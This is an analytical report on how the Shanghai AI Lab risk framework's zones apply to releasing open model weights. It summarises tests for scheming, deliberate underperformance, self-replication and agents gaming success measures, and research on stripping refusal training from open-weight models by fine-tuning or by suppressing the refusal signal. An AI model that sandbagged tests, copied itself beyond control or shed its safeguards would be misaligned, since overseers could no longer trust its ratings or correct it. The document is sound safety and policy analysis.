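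The framework also suggests methods for updating the estimated probability of a harmful event when new evidence arrives, such as a failed red-teaming attempt. If the estimate rises after a model's weights are published, it is too late to change the release decision.

The framework is less clear about how hard a developer must try to draw out a model's capabilities when measuring them. Running a model "without additional safeguards" could mean switching off the filters around it or removing its trained refusals of harmful requests. The framework's discussion of analysis does mention attackers who fine-tune without limit, which is possible mainly for someone who has the weights. Meta is more explicit that, for an open release, it trains the model in the dangerous field itself.

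### Red lines and yellow lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab's technical report applying version 1.0 of the framework to actual models, defines red lines as intolerable thresholds and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. Tse and colleagues describe the red lines in version 2.0 as unacceptable outcomes.

A developer can observe an indicator in a test, but not an outcome such as a successful attack on a power grid, which the developer is trying to prevent. To find that a model has crossed a red line before release, the developer has to predict from test results whether the model would cause harm in a given scenario. Two careful teams could agree on every test score and still disagree about that prediction. This makes the red line harder to apply than a fixed score like the one Meta uses for its hacking puzzles, although it is closer to what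 people worry about.

The 2025 report examined seven areas, and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* website explains what the tests in each area look for:

| Area | What the tests examine |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises and autonomous attacks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and the ability to find and fix faults in laboratory protocols |
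| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation |
| Scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberate underperformance on tests |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | AI research outside the control that people intended |
| Self-replication | Both the ability and the tendency of a model to copy itself |
| Collusion | Several AI agents cooperating in fraud |

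The scheming tests also help a developer judge how far to trust the other tests. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking exercise would look safer than it is. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, it also releases the hidden ability.

### What each zone requires

The two lines divide models into three zones. The technical report and Tse and colleagues' later summary describe the zones in slightly different terms:

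| Zone | Technical report, July 2025 | Tse and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk; routine deployment and continuous monitoring | Safe to deploy with standard measures |
| Yellow | Strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorization |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

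The change from "suspension" to the milder-sounding "restriction" is weak evidence that version 2.0 relaxed the rule, because the later wording comes from a one-line summary by other people. "Authorization" is more interesting because it implies that somebody has to approve a yellow-zone deployment, whereas the 2025 wording specifies only what the deployment should look like.

A developer whose model falls in the yellow zone may continue after adding safeguards, which makes the zone a "ladder" in Ziosi and colleagues' terms. The red zone is a "tripwire", because the developer has to stop, at least until a new evaluation gives a better result.

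Even for the green zone, the 2025 wording includes continuous monitoring. The project's website describes ongoing monitoring as periodic re-evaluation, with a record of each version's results and of how the main risks change over time. A developer can do this with its own copy of the model, so on this more practical reading it can publish a green model's weights and keep checking whether the green rating still holds. If monitoring instead means watching how people use the model, the developer cannot do it once users run the model on their own machines.

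### From a hacking scenario to a decision

Cyber offence shows how the stages fit together. The developer starts with a scenario, such as one the framework outlines in which a criminal uses a model's ability to discover software vulnerabilities to get past a target's controls. The enabling capability is finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. The threat source is the criminal, and the environment includes the target's defences and any checks on the criminal's access to the model.

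In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a piece of text that testers have hidden there. In an autonomous-attack test, the model has to carry out an attack by itself. Autonomous-attack tests are closer to the scenario because real intruders have to string many steps together, and a model that solves single puzzles may still fail partway through an attack.

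The developer compares the results with the yellow line for cyber offence. A model below the line is green in this area, and the developer may deploy it routinely but should keep evaluating it. Every model in the laboratory's 2025 evaluation was green for cyber offence.

If a later model crosses the yellow line, its developer has to strengthen the safeguards and keep control of the deployment. On a hosted service, the developer could check the identity of customers who want the model for security work, block requests to attack real targets, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Security researchers would still get a useful tool, and the developer could close the accounts of people who abused it.

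A model is red if further analysis shows that it could cause the unacceptable outcome. The developer then suspends development, deployment or both, looks for ways to lower the risk, and evaluates the model again.

Shanghai AI Lab reports a separate zone for each risk area, so a model can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion. A developer hosting that model could restrict political messaging, for example, and leave programming alone. Publishing the weights normally makes every ability available at once, so a developer deciding whether to publish would have to go by the model's worst zone in any area. The lab's summary of the zones gives no rule for combining them into a single decision about releasing weights.

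### Whether a red-zone halt covers the weights

The 2025 report's short summary of the red-zone rule does not mention weights or open source, though the full text of version 1.0 may. It is unclear from the summary whether a developer would break the rule by uploading the weights of a red-zone model.

On a common-sense reading, a rule against deploying a dangerous model also covers releasing its weights. If a model is too dangerous to offer on servers that the developer can monitor and switch off, it is also too dangerous to give to everyone without those controls. Blocking the hosted service but allowing the weights to be uploaded would defeat the rule's purpose.

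The word "deployment" is ambiguous. In software, deploying a program usually means putting it into operation, so a company that uploads weights but runs no service could claim that it has only released the model and that the people who download it are the ones deploying it. Tse and colleagues use the word both ways. They write that anyone can download an open-weight model and deploy it, and they refer to "downstream deployers", but they also place fully open weights at one end of a range of "deployment options" for the developer. Since Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, that range is some evidence that "deployment" in the framework is meant to include publishing weights.

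The rule's "and/or" creates another gap. Read literally, it lets a developer comply by suspending development alone, while still selling the existing model or even publishing it. The wording makes more sense if the developer has to choose the suspension that addresses the risk. A model that copies itself or conducts research outside human control may be dangerous even inside the laboratory, so the developer has to stop development. Outsiders can misuse a model for hacking only if they have access to it, so in that case the developer has to stop deployment. On this reading, the suspension for a model that is red because of misuse also covers publication.

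A suspension is also temporary, ending once the developer adds safeguards and the model passes its next evaluation. That is reasonable for hosted use, but a pass that depended on hosted safeguards should not count towards publishing the weights. The red-zone rule as summarised in 2025 does not make this distinction, so the developer would have to draw it from the E-T-C analysis.

It is fairly safe to infer from a red-zone halt that the developer should withhold the weights. Models that are safe enough to host but dangerous to release for download are harder cases. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a paper on how to assess companies' safety policies, suggests that developers could set additional red lines for open-sourcing, beyond the ones for training and deployment. A red line for open-sourcing could be set at a lower level of danger than the one for hosting. Without it,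 the decision falls under the yellow-zone rules.

### Whether yellow-zone controls can survive publication

Version 2.0 is more specific about the yellow zone. According to Tse and colleagues, its mitigations rely on identity checks on users (often called "know your customer", or KYC), restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. They conclude that all three depend on the developer controlling the interface between users and the model, and that the developer loses this control when the weights are public.

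Even an identity check at the point of download covers only the first recipient, who can pass the file on.

Tse and colleagues state that these controls do not work for public weights. The conclusion that a developer must therefore withhold the weights of a yellow model is an inference, and it holds only if the controls are obligatory. A "toolkit" of mitigations may instead be a set of options from which a developer chooses what suits its case. The developer of a yellow model could then rely on safeguards inside the model, such as refusal training, and claim to have strengthened its mitigations as the framework requires.

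The 2025 wording leaves less room for that argument. It requires controlled deployment as well as stronger mitigations, so better safety training alone is not enough. Model weights that anyone may copy, alter and run for any purpose are not under control in any ordinary sense. The controlled deployment requirement is the best support in the general rules for keeping a yellow-zone model's weights private, and it applies at a much lower level of danger than the red-zone halt.

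The framework requires controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone but does not specify how long it must last. A developer could start with a hosted service, then give vetted partners access, and finally publish the weights, claiming that deployment was controlled throughout the risk assessment. If the assessment moved the model to green, publishing the weights would be consistent with the rules. If the model was still yellow, publication would end the required control, and the developer would have to explain why the model no longer needed it.

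A gated download falls in between. The developer can vet each recipient and make them accept conditions, but this control depends on every recipient keeping the file safe. Sharing the file with a few security companies may be defensible. It becomes less so as the number of recipients grows, since a single leak would end the developer's control.

The table separates the stated rules from what they imply for a weight file:

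| Zone | Stated rule | Implication for public weights | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment, continuous monitoring | The developer may publish and should keep re-evaluating | Whether the rating allows for later fine-tuning |
| Yellow | Strengthened mitigations, controlled deployment | The developer should not publish without restriction | Whether publication may follow a controlled period |
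| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | The developer should withhold the weights | Whether "deployment" includes publication |

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), to version 1.5 on 15 February 2026. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* website describes this as an incremental update that evaluates more recent models and uses newer benchmarks. Version 1.5 of the report presents a new round of tests under the existing approach. The next version of the framework itself came in July 2026.

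The red lines of version 2.0 cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues say the details fill four tables. They mention chemical safety only in a footnote that lists the red lines again, while their main text names the other four areas. Chemical risks may share a table with biological ones, as they shared a test area in 2025, but their separate mention in the footnote suggests that they have their own specification.

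The 2026 list looks shorter than the list of seven areas tested in 2025. Uncontrolled AI research, scheming and self-replication no longer appear by name, but all three are ways a system could escape human control, so they fit under the loss-of-control heading. Collusion among agents might fit there too. The 2026 list covers the kinds of harm that have red lines, whereas the 2025 list covers what the laboratory measured. Several measurements can inform one red line, so the shorter list does not mean that subjects were dropped.

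The list is also narrower than the framework's four risk domains. It covers misuse and loss of control, but not systemic risks or accidents in critical infrastructure. If a developer found that a model made dangerous mistakes when helping to run a power station, the framework would call for mitigation but not suspension, unless version 2.0 has a red line for this elsewhere. The omission matters somewhat in practice for models with public weights, because the developer cannot stop a power company from installing them.

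Tse and colleagues write that many of version 2.0's procedures assume that the developer can limit access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Concordia AI co-wrote both documents, so this is close to an insider's reading. The claim is stronger than saying that the general framework neglects open models, because even if a developer followed the procedures conscientiously, some of them could stop working once the weights were published.

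The November 2026 companion explicitly applies the zones to release decisions. In the four months before it came out, the rule for yellow-zone models called for controls that depended on running the model on a server, even if the developer planned to publish the weights.

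## What the framework's own evaluations found about models already released

Shanghai AI Lab first applied the zones in its July 2025 technical report, for which it tested eighteen models released by 10 July, when the evaluation ended. Thirteen were open-weight: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. The other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laboratory had developed none of the eighteen, so the developers were free to ignore its ratings.

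Some of the open-weight models were close to the best closed ones in the group. In the general capability scores the laboratory reports, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini both reached 86.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition. R1 was behind on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, with 50.3% against o4-mini's 61.2%.

### Turning a warning line into a test

To make a yellow line measurable, the laboratory starts from an outcome it considers unacceptable, describes a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it, and gives the model a task from that scenario. Its summary of the results lists the zone for each area but not the cut-off scores, so the tasks are the best guide to what a rating means.

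The self-replication task is the most clear-cut. The model has to make a working copy of its weights, application code and software environment on other machines without human supervision. Public weights make this easier because an agent running on an open-weight model can download its own weights, whereas a closed model would have to get them off its developer's servers.

For biological risks, one task has the model find mistakes in laboratory protocols, since help with failed experiments could lower the technical barrier to making a weapon. Another tests what the model knows about dangerous biology, how well it reasons about the subject, and how often it refuses to share what it knows. Knowledge and refusal both matter for a hosted model, but knowledge matters more when the weights are public, because a user may be able to train the refusals away. A model that knows a lot and refuses often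 could therefore get an acceptable combined score and still be a poor candidate for open release.

The laboratory's main concern about persuasion is that a model could change opinions by hidden or unfair means, against the target's interests. But its test counts any significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion, so a model that is good at debating would also score highly. This makes it harder to say how much danger a yellow rating for persuasion represents.

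The test for uncontrolled AI research checks only whether a model secretly pursues a different goal while appearing to follow its developers' goals. A green result means that the model did not show this tendency to a worrying degree, though it may still be good at AI research. The result may not hold once the weights are public, because further training can change a model's tendencies as well as its skills.

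### The July 2025 results

No model crossed a red line. The table shows the results by area and what the laboratory changed when it updated the tests in February 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer.

| Area | Result, July 2025 | Change in version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models below the yellow line | More attack scenarios |
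| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Ten newly released models |
| Scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Training on slightly contaminated data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models below the yellow line | Agents that change through their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A threat of termination and limited resources |
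| Collusion | No zone | None |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk that it cannot judge from a model's capability alone. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually fallen among newer models. Every model was in the green zone for cyber offence, but a developer should take the falling scores into account before releasing its next model.

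### What a yellow rating meant for public weights

Some of the yellow models were almost certainly open-weight. "Most" of eighteen means at least ten, and only five of the eighteen were closed, so at least five open-weight models were yellow if the laboratory ran the persuasion test on all eighteen.

Developers of the open-weight models could no longer provide the controlled deployment that the yellow zone requires. They could still restrict their own hosted copies, warn companies that built on the weights, and hold back a more persuasive successor. The laboratory recommends none of these steps in the conclusions at the front of the report. It asks researchers to pay more attention to the falling safety scores and calls for "collective action" on frontier risks. It also repeats the general rule for yellow models, but does not discuss how the rule applies to a model that anyone can already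 download.

If the rule had been applied strictly, so that a yellow rating in any area barred publication, the persuasion ratings alone would have kept the weights of most current models private. This could mean that the industry was routinely releasing models it should have controlled, or that the line was too low to be useful for release decisions. The laboratory called its boundaries preliminary, and a line that most models cross does little to help a developer decide which ones to hold back.

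Another argument for release is that the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available, was small. Several persuasive models were already public, so withholding one more of the same strength would have protected few people. This argument does not cover a model that is clearly more persuasive than its predecessors, and under it, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone else.

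For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. A company hosting a model can keep running it during that work and add restrictions later, but one about to publish weights has good reason to wait for the answer. The zones have no category for models whose risk is not yet known. Version 1.5 left the question open because biological and chemical risks were not among the five areas it updated.

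### Models as released and models after further training

All eighteen models on the 2025 list are versions their developers released, with no further training by the laboratory. The ratings therefore describe the models as released and don't measure what others could turn them into, which is the more important question for open weights.

The general capability scores suggest how large the difference can be. QwQ-32b is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on its Qwen2.5 series. The list also includes an ordinary Qwen-2.5 model of the same size, 32 billion parameters, so the two show roughly what additional training can do. Qwen-3-32b shows a change that needs no training at all, because users can switch its step-by-step "thinking" on or off. The scores are percentages:

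| Test | Qwen-2.5-32b | QwQ-32b | Qwen-3-32b, thinking off | Qwen-3-32b, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.8 | 90.0 | 63.7 | 90.8 |
| Olympiad programming (USACO) | 7.2 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 |
| Multi-step assistant tasks (GAIA) | 13.3 | 8.5 | 33.9 | 26.1 |

Reasoning training roughly tripled the mathematics score and raised the olympiad programming score almost fivefold, although the assistant score fell. These tests don't measure danger, but the only models in the yellow zone for scheming and self-replication were reasoning models. A green rating for an ordinary open-weight model may therefore not hold after someone trains it to reason.

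Few people who download weights could repeat what Alibaba did, because most have far less money and expertise. But one capable team would be enough, so testing only the released version gives a lower limit on what people can get out of the weights.

### What changed in version 1.5

For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues tested thirteen models available by the end of January 2026. Seven were open-weight, and six of those came from the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K2, has a trillion parameters, while the largest in the 2025 group had 685 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance each had one open-weight and one closed model on the list. Alibaba kept its flagship, Qwen3-max, closed, so it was already choosing between release modes. Liu and colleagues give no reason for the choice.

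Liu and colleagues give the spread of open-weight models as one of four reasons for the update. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, showing that open models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. They conclude that strong open models need more risk assessment. Their summary does not say when a developer should withhold one, and unlike the 2025 summary, it does not sort the models into zones. The framework's deployment rules depend on the zone, so a developer could learn from the summary that a risk had grown but not which rule applied.

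The laboratory made its cyber tests more realistic by adding 17 scenarios to PACEbench, its test of autonomous attacks, which now has 32 environments. It also ran the simpler hacking puzzles to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker. The models solved easy and moderately difficult puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). When a first attempt failed, they usually could not find the mistake and try a different approach.

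Later open-weight models have become better at sustained cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. According to NIST, the American standards agency, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. These tests do not use the Shanghai framework's yellow line, so they cannot show that either model crossed it. Still, given these results, a developer should not rely on the green cyber ratings of July 2025 when releasing a newer model.

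The experiment most relevant to weight release concerns dishonesty. Narrow training on bad examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on mostly sound data and found that the models became dishonest on other subjects when just 1% to 5% of the examples were bad. Someone adapting an open-weight model for a harmless purpose could easily have that many bad examples in their data without noticing. The developer's own honesty test results would then no longer hold for the model people were using.

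Unlike the 2025 list of models, this experiment takes further training into account, but it covers only accidental damage. A release decision also has to allow for attackers who deliberately train the model to stop refusing, or to get better at hacking or biology. Accidental damage can also happen when customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the provider can check the training data and delete a model that turns out badly.

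### Whether the new mitigations survive release

Version 1.5 also proposes ways to reduce the risks. If these worked on models with public weights, a developer might be able to bring a yellow model down to green before publishing it. How useful they are for this depends on where they operate.

To counter cyber offence, the laboratory has one group of AI agents attack a system while another repairs it, over several rounds. It found that this method, which it calls RvB ("Red Team vs. Blue Team"), improved the repair of vulnerabilities. RvB protects the systems an attacker might target, so it helps no matter who has the attacking model. But it does not make the model safer to release, and an organisation benefits only if it repairs its systems before somebody attacks them.

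The persuasion measure seems to protect the target too. Liu and colleagues describe it as a training method against "persuasion vulnerabilities", and it reduced the shift in opinion by as much as 62.36% without harming general ability. The training makes a model harder to manipulate, but people cannot be trained this way, so it would do little to stop somebody from using a downloaded model to manipulate voters or customers.

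The laboratory recommends keeping flawed examples out of the training data to reduce dishonesty. A developer can do this before release, and any improvement is built into the released weights, but reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only marginally. Anyone who later trains the model can also add bad examples back.

The results for agents are the most discouraging. As agents build up memories and create their own tools, they can learn unsafe shortcuts, such as gaming the measure of success or reusing a tool that contains malicious code. Liu and colleagues found that instructions reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. Anyone running their own copy of a model can also delete them. More reassuringly, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

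None of these measures gives a developer control over a model after publication. Only careful selection of the training data changes the weights that others receive, and its measured effect was small. The mitigations in version 1.5 therefore do little to justify treating a yellow model as ready for public release.

### The Risk Monitoring Platform and its August 2026 threshold

The technical reports came out seven months apart and covered different groups of models. Concordia AI set up its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to follow the risks more regularly. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from fifteen developers. Concordia AI created it because developers' assessments of their own models lacked common standards and independent checks, and one-off tests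 by outsiders did not show changes over time.

The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026, Concordia AI announced the results for the first quarter of 2026 under the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. The improvement benefits hosted services, but its value for open-weight models depends on whether the safeguards withstand fine-tuning meant to remove them.

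Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it announced that "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline does not identify the threshold, the models or whether their weights were public. The threshold could be a level on the platform's own index or one of the Shanghai framework's lines, and only a framework line would come with a deployment rule. Comparisons with earlier results also need some care, because the announcement came less than four weeks after the platform changed versions, and a new method can raise an index even if the models stay the same.

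Two Chinese developers took steps on cyber risk at about this time, but there is no established link to the platform's finding. Sentinel reports that Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai claimed was approaching frontier models in cyber capability. According to a Concordia AI headline in late October, Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Both developers could have acted on their own tests or for other reasons.

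The platform can provide the continuing evaluation that the framework expects even for green models, without relying on developers' own reports. But it has no power over releases. To affect one, Concordia AI would have to test the model before the developer published the weights, and the developer would have to agree in advance what to do if the model crossed the threshold.

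## Experiments on whether safeguards survive after weights are released

A model in the Shanghai framework's yellow zone needs stronger safeguards before deployment. If anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards, the rule effectively bans open release of yellow-zone models, because they are acceptable only with safeguards in place.

Researchers test whether safeguards survive release by tampering with open-weight models, changing the weights or internal workings to try to make the safeguards fail. The experiments concern safeguards built into the weights, because filters on requests and answers are lost when the weights are published. These built-in safeguards include refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, and data filtering, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Refusal training has failed nearly every serious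 test, while data filtering has done much better, at least for biology.

### What refusal training leaves behind

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares models with and without their safeguards. It covers five sizes of Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

Publishing realistic questions about weapons with expert answers would be dangerous in itself, so they estimated a model's usefulness to an attacker from two separate scores. Accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, from a set of 1,111 about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They multiplied the two:

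effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The largest Llama model answered about 85% of the biology questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy answers 5% of harmful requests, its score is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If it answers 95%, the highest rate in the study after the safeguards were removed, its score is 0.81. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the questions correctly, so it would score only 0.52 if it also answered 95% of harmful requests. The gap between a model with safeguards and a copy without them therefore widens as models get larger and more accurate.

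Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards on, regardless of size. A developer who tested only the version meant for release would see almost no difference in danger between small and large models.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed models' safeguards either by training the models on just 51 harmful examples or, without any training, by suppressing the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. Neither method changed accuracy much. Training typically made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but suppressing the signal hardly affected them. The original safety training had stopped the models from revealing dangerous knowledge but had not removed it.

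The combined score is a rough measure that may overstate the danger, because a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. With four choices per question, a model that answered every question at random would still score about 0.25. The difference between the scores of a model and its stripped copy is more informative than either score alone.

### Attempts to make refusals last

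Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards withstand tampering. They often measure success by how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model has seen a few examples. Developers of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a review of the field, reports much worse results when other teams attack the defences. The best last for several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens.

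One reason for the difference is that an attack's success can depend on small details of how the attacker trains the model. If a defence's developers try only a few settings, it may look strong only because they chose those settings badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack to find the most damaging settings. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

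An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how specific and convincing they were. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model may agree to everything without giving useful answers. When they dropped this requirement, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

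All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR, a hardening method, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the hardened model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original.

In a preliminary test, larger models' refusals were no more durable than those of smaller models. Under one attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and the 8-billion version 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion version 0.83 (higher scores are less safe). All of these models are much smaller than the leading Chinese open-weight models.

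Some defences helped against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B's score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Every model with a tuned defence still scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

A defence like Booster might therefore protect a company that unknowingly trains a model on slightly contaminated data. This is a real problem, since even harmless training made the models somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. But people who remove the safeguards on purpose have no reason to use the weak attack.

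### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a weapon can reveal less about it when its refusals fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged those with at least two. In the strict version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and put harmless ones back, which reduced the share removed from that phase to about 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

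The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid those other defences.

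The 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the models, and developers' estimates of how well their safeguards resist attack have tended to fall when outsiders test them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack on the safeguards could probably get more out of the models. The models were also much weaker than current frontier models, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out a real-world attack.

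Even a safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may not be enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a lack of computing power would stop few attackers. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material could be a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to get.

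O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models also did well on dangerous questions when the prompt contained the relevant information, using 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. A model with a search tool could find such texts itself. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, largely prevented the models from using the supplied information to answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first trained the model further and then gave it the information.

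O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool without it. Their argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project. Human experts search better than novices, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested whether large models with more background knowledge also search better. If they do, filtering would still help, because a model without that knowledge would make worse use of what it finds.

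Less thorough filtering may achieve very little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction in its biology data. Half a dataset may be enough for a model to learn from, although companies publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

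Filtering may also be less suitable for other dangers. Leaving out toxic text has not reliably made models resist tampering, perhaps because answering a harmful request requires little specialised knowledge. It is unclear whether filtering works for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. That limits its use for the Chinese open-weight models that have recently improved most visibly at cyberattacks.

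Another difficulty is that a developer has to filter the data before training, when it doesn't yet know how dangerous the model will be. If the finished model is rated yellow, the developer may have to retrain it from scratch.

A developer could also keep part of the model on its own servers so that users don't get a complete copy. In research on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how much harder this is with large ones. Another option is to release the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

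### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot rely on safeguards may still release a model that is safe enough without them. To show that the model is safe enough, the developer has to test what it could do if an attacker trained it for harm.

Before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger, 120-billion-parameter version. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

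In one biology test, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The retrained version still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

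The hacking results were less worrying. Training on 264 security puzzles did not clearly improve the model's performance, which stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have since got much further.

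These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Even after harmful training, gpt-oss still performed below o3 overall, so the case for releasing it did not depend on its safeguards surviving. A developer could apply the same principle to the Shanghai zones by publishing only models that would stay in the green zone after an attacker had removed their safeguards and trained them further. This test would be much stricter than those used for the laboratory's 2025 ratings.

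OpenAI's test can still underestimate the danger because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. An attacker might gain more by teaching the model some of the material OpenAI had filtered out.

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded open-weight model family from each of ten developers, all released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a published tampering test. The technical reports for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did not mention such tests or any training to resist tampering. Qwen3's report had one to three sentences on selecting safe training data, and the other two had none. The companies may have done more than they reported.

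Not every open release needs a test on OpenAI's scale. Dombrowski and colleagues' free toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single eight-GPU machine, so many developers could at least measure how much capability their refusal training hides. A more expensive search for a model's full capability makes most sense near the frontier, where a release is most likely to give attackers something new. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields.

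### When a small added risk justifies release

Developers can also argue that a model whose safeguards fail poses little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts closed models and other technologies among the existing alternatives. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little once the weights were published. On most of their biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

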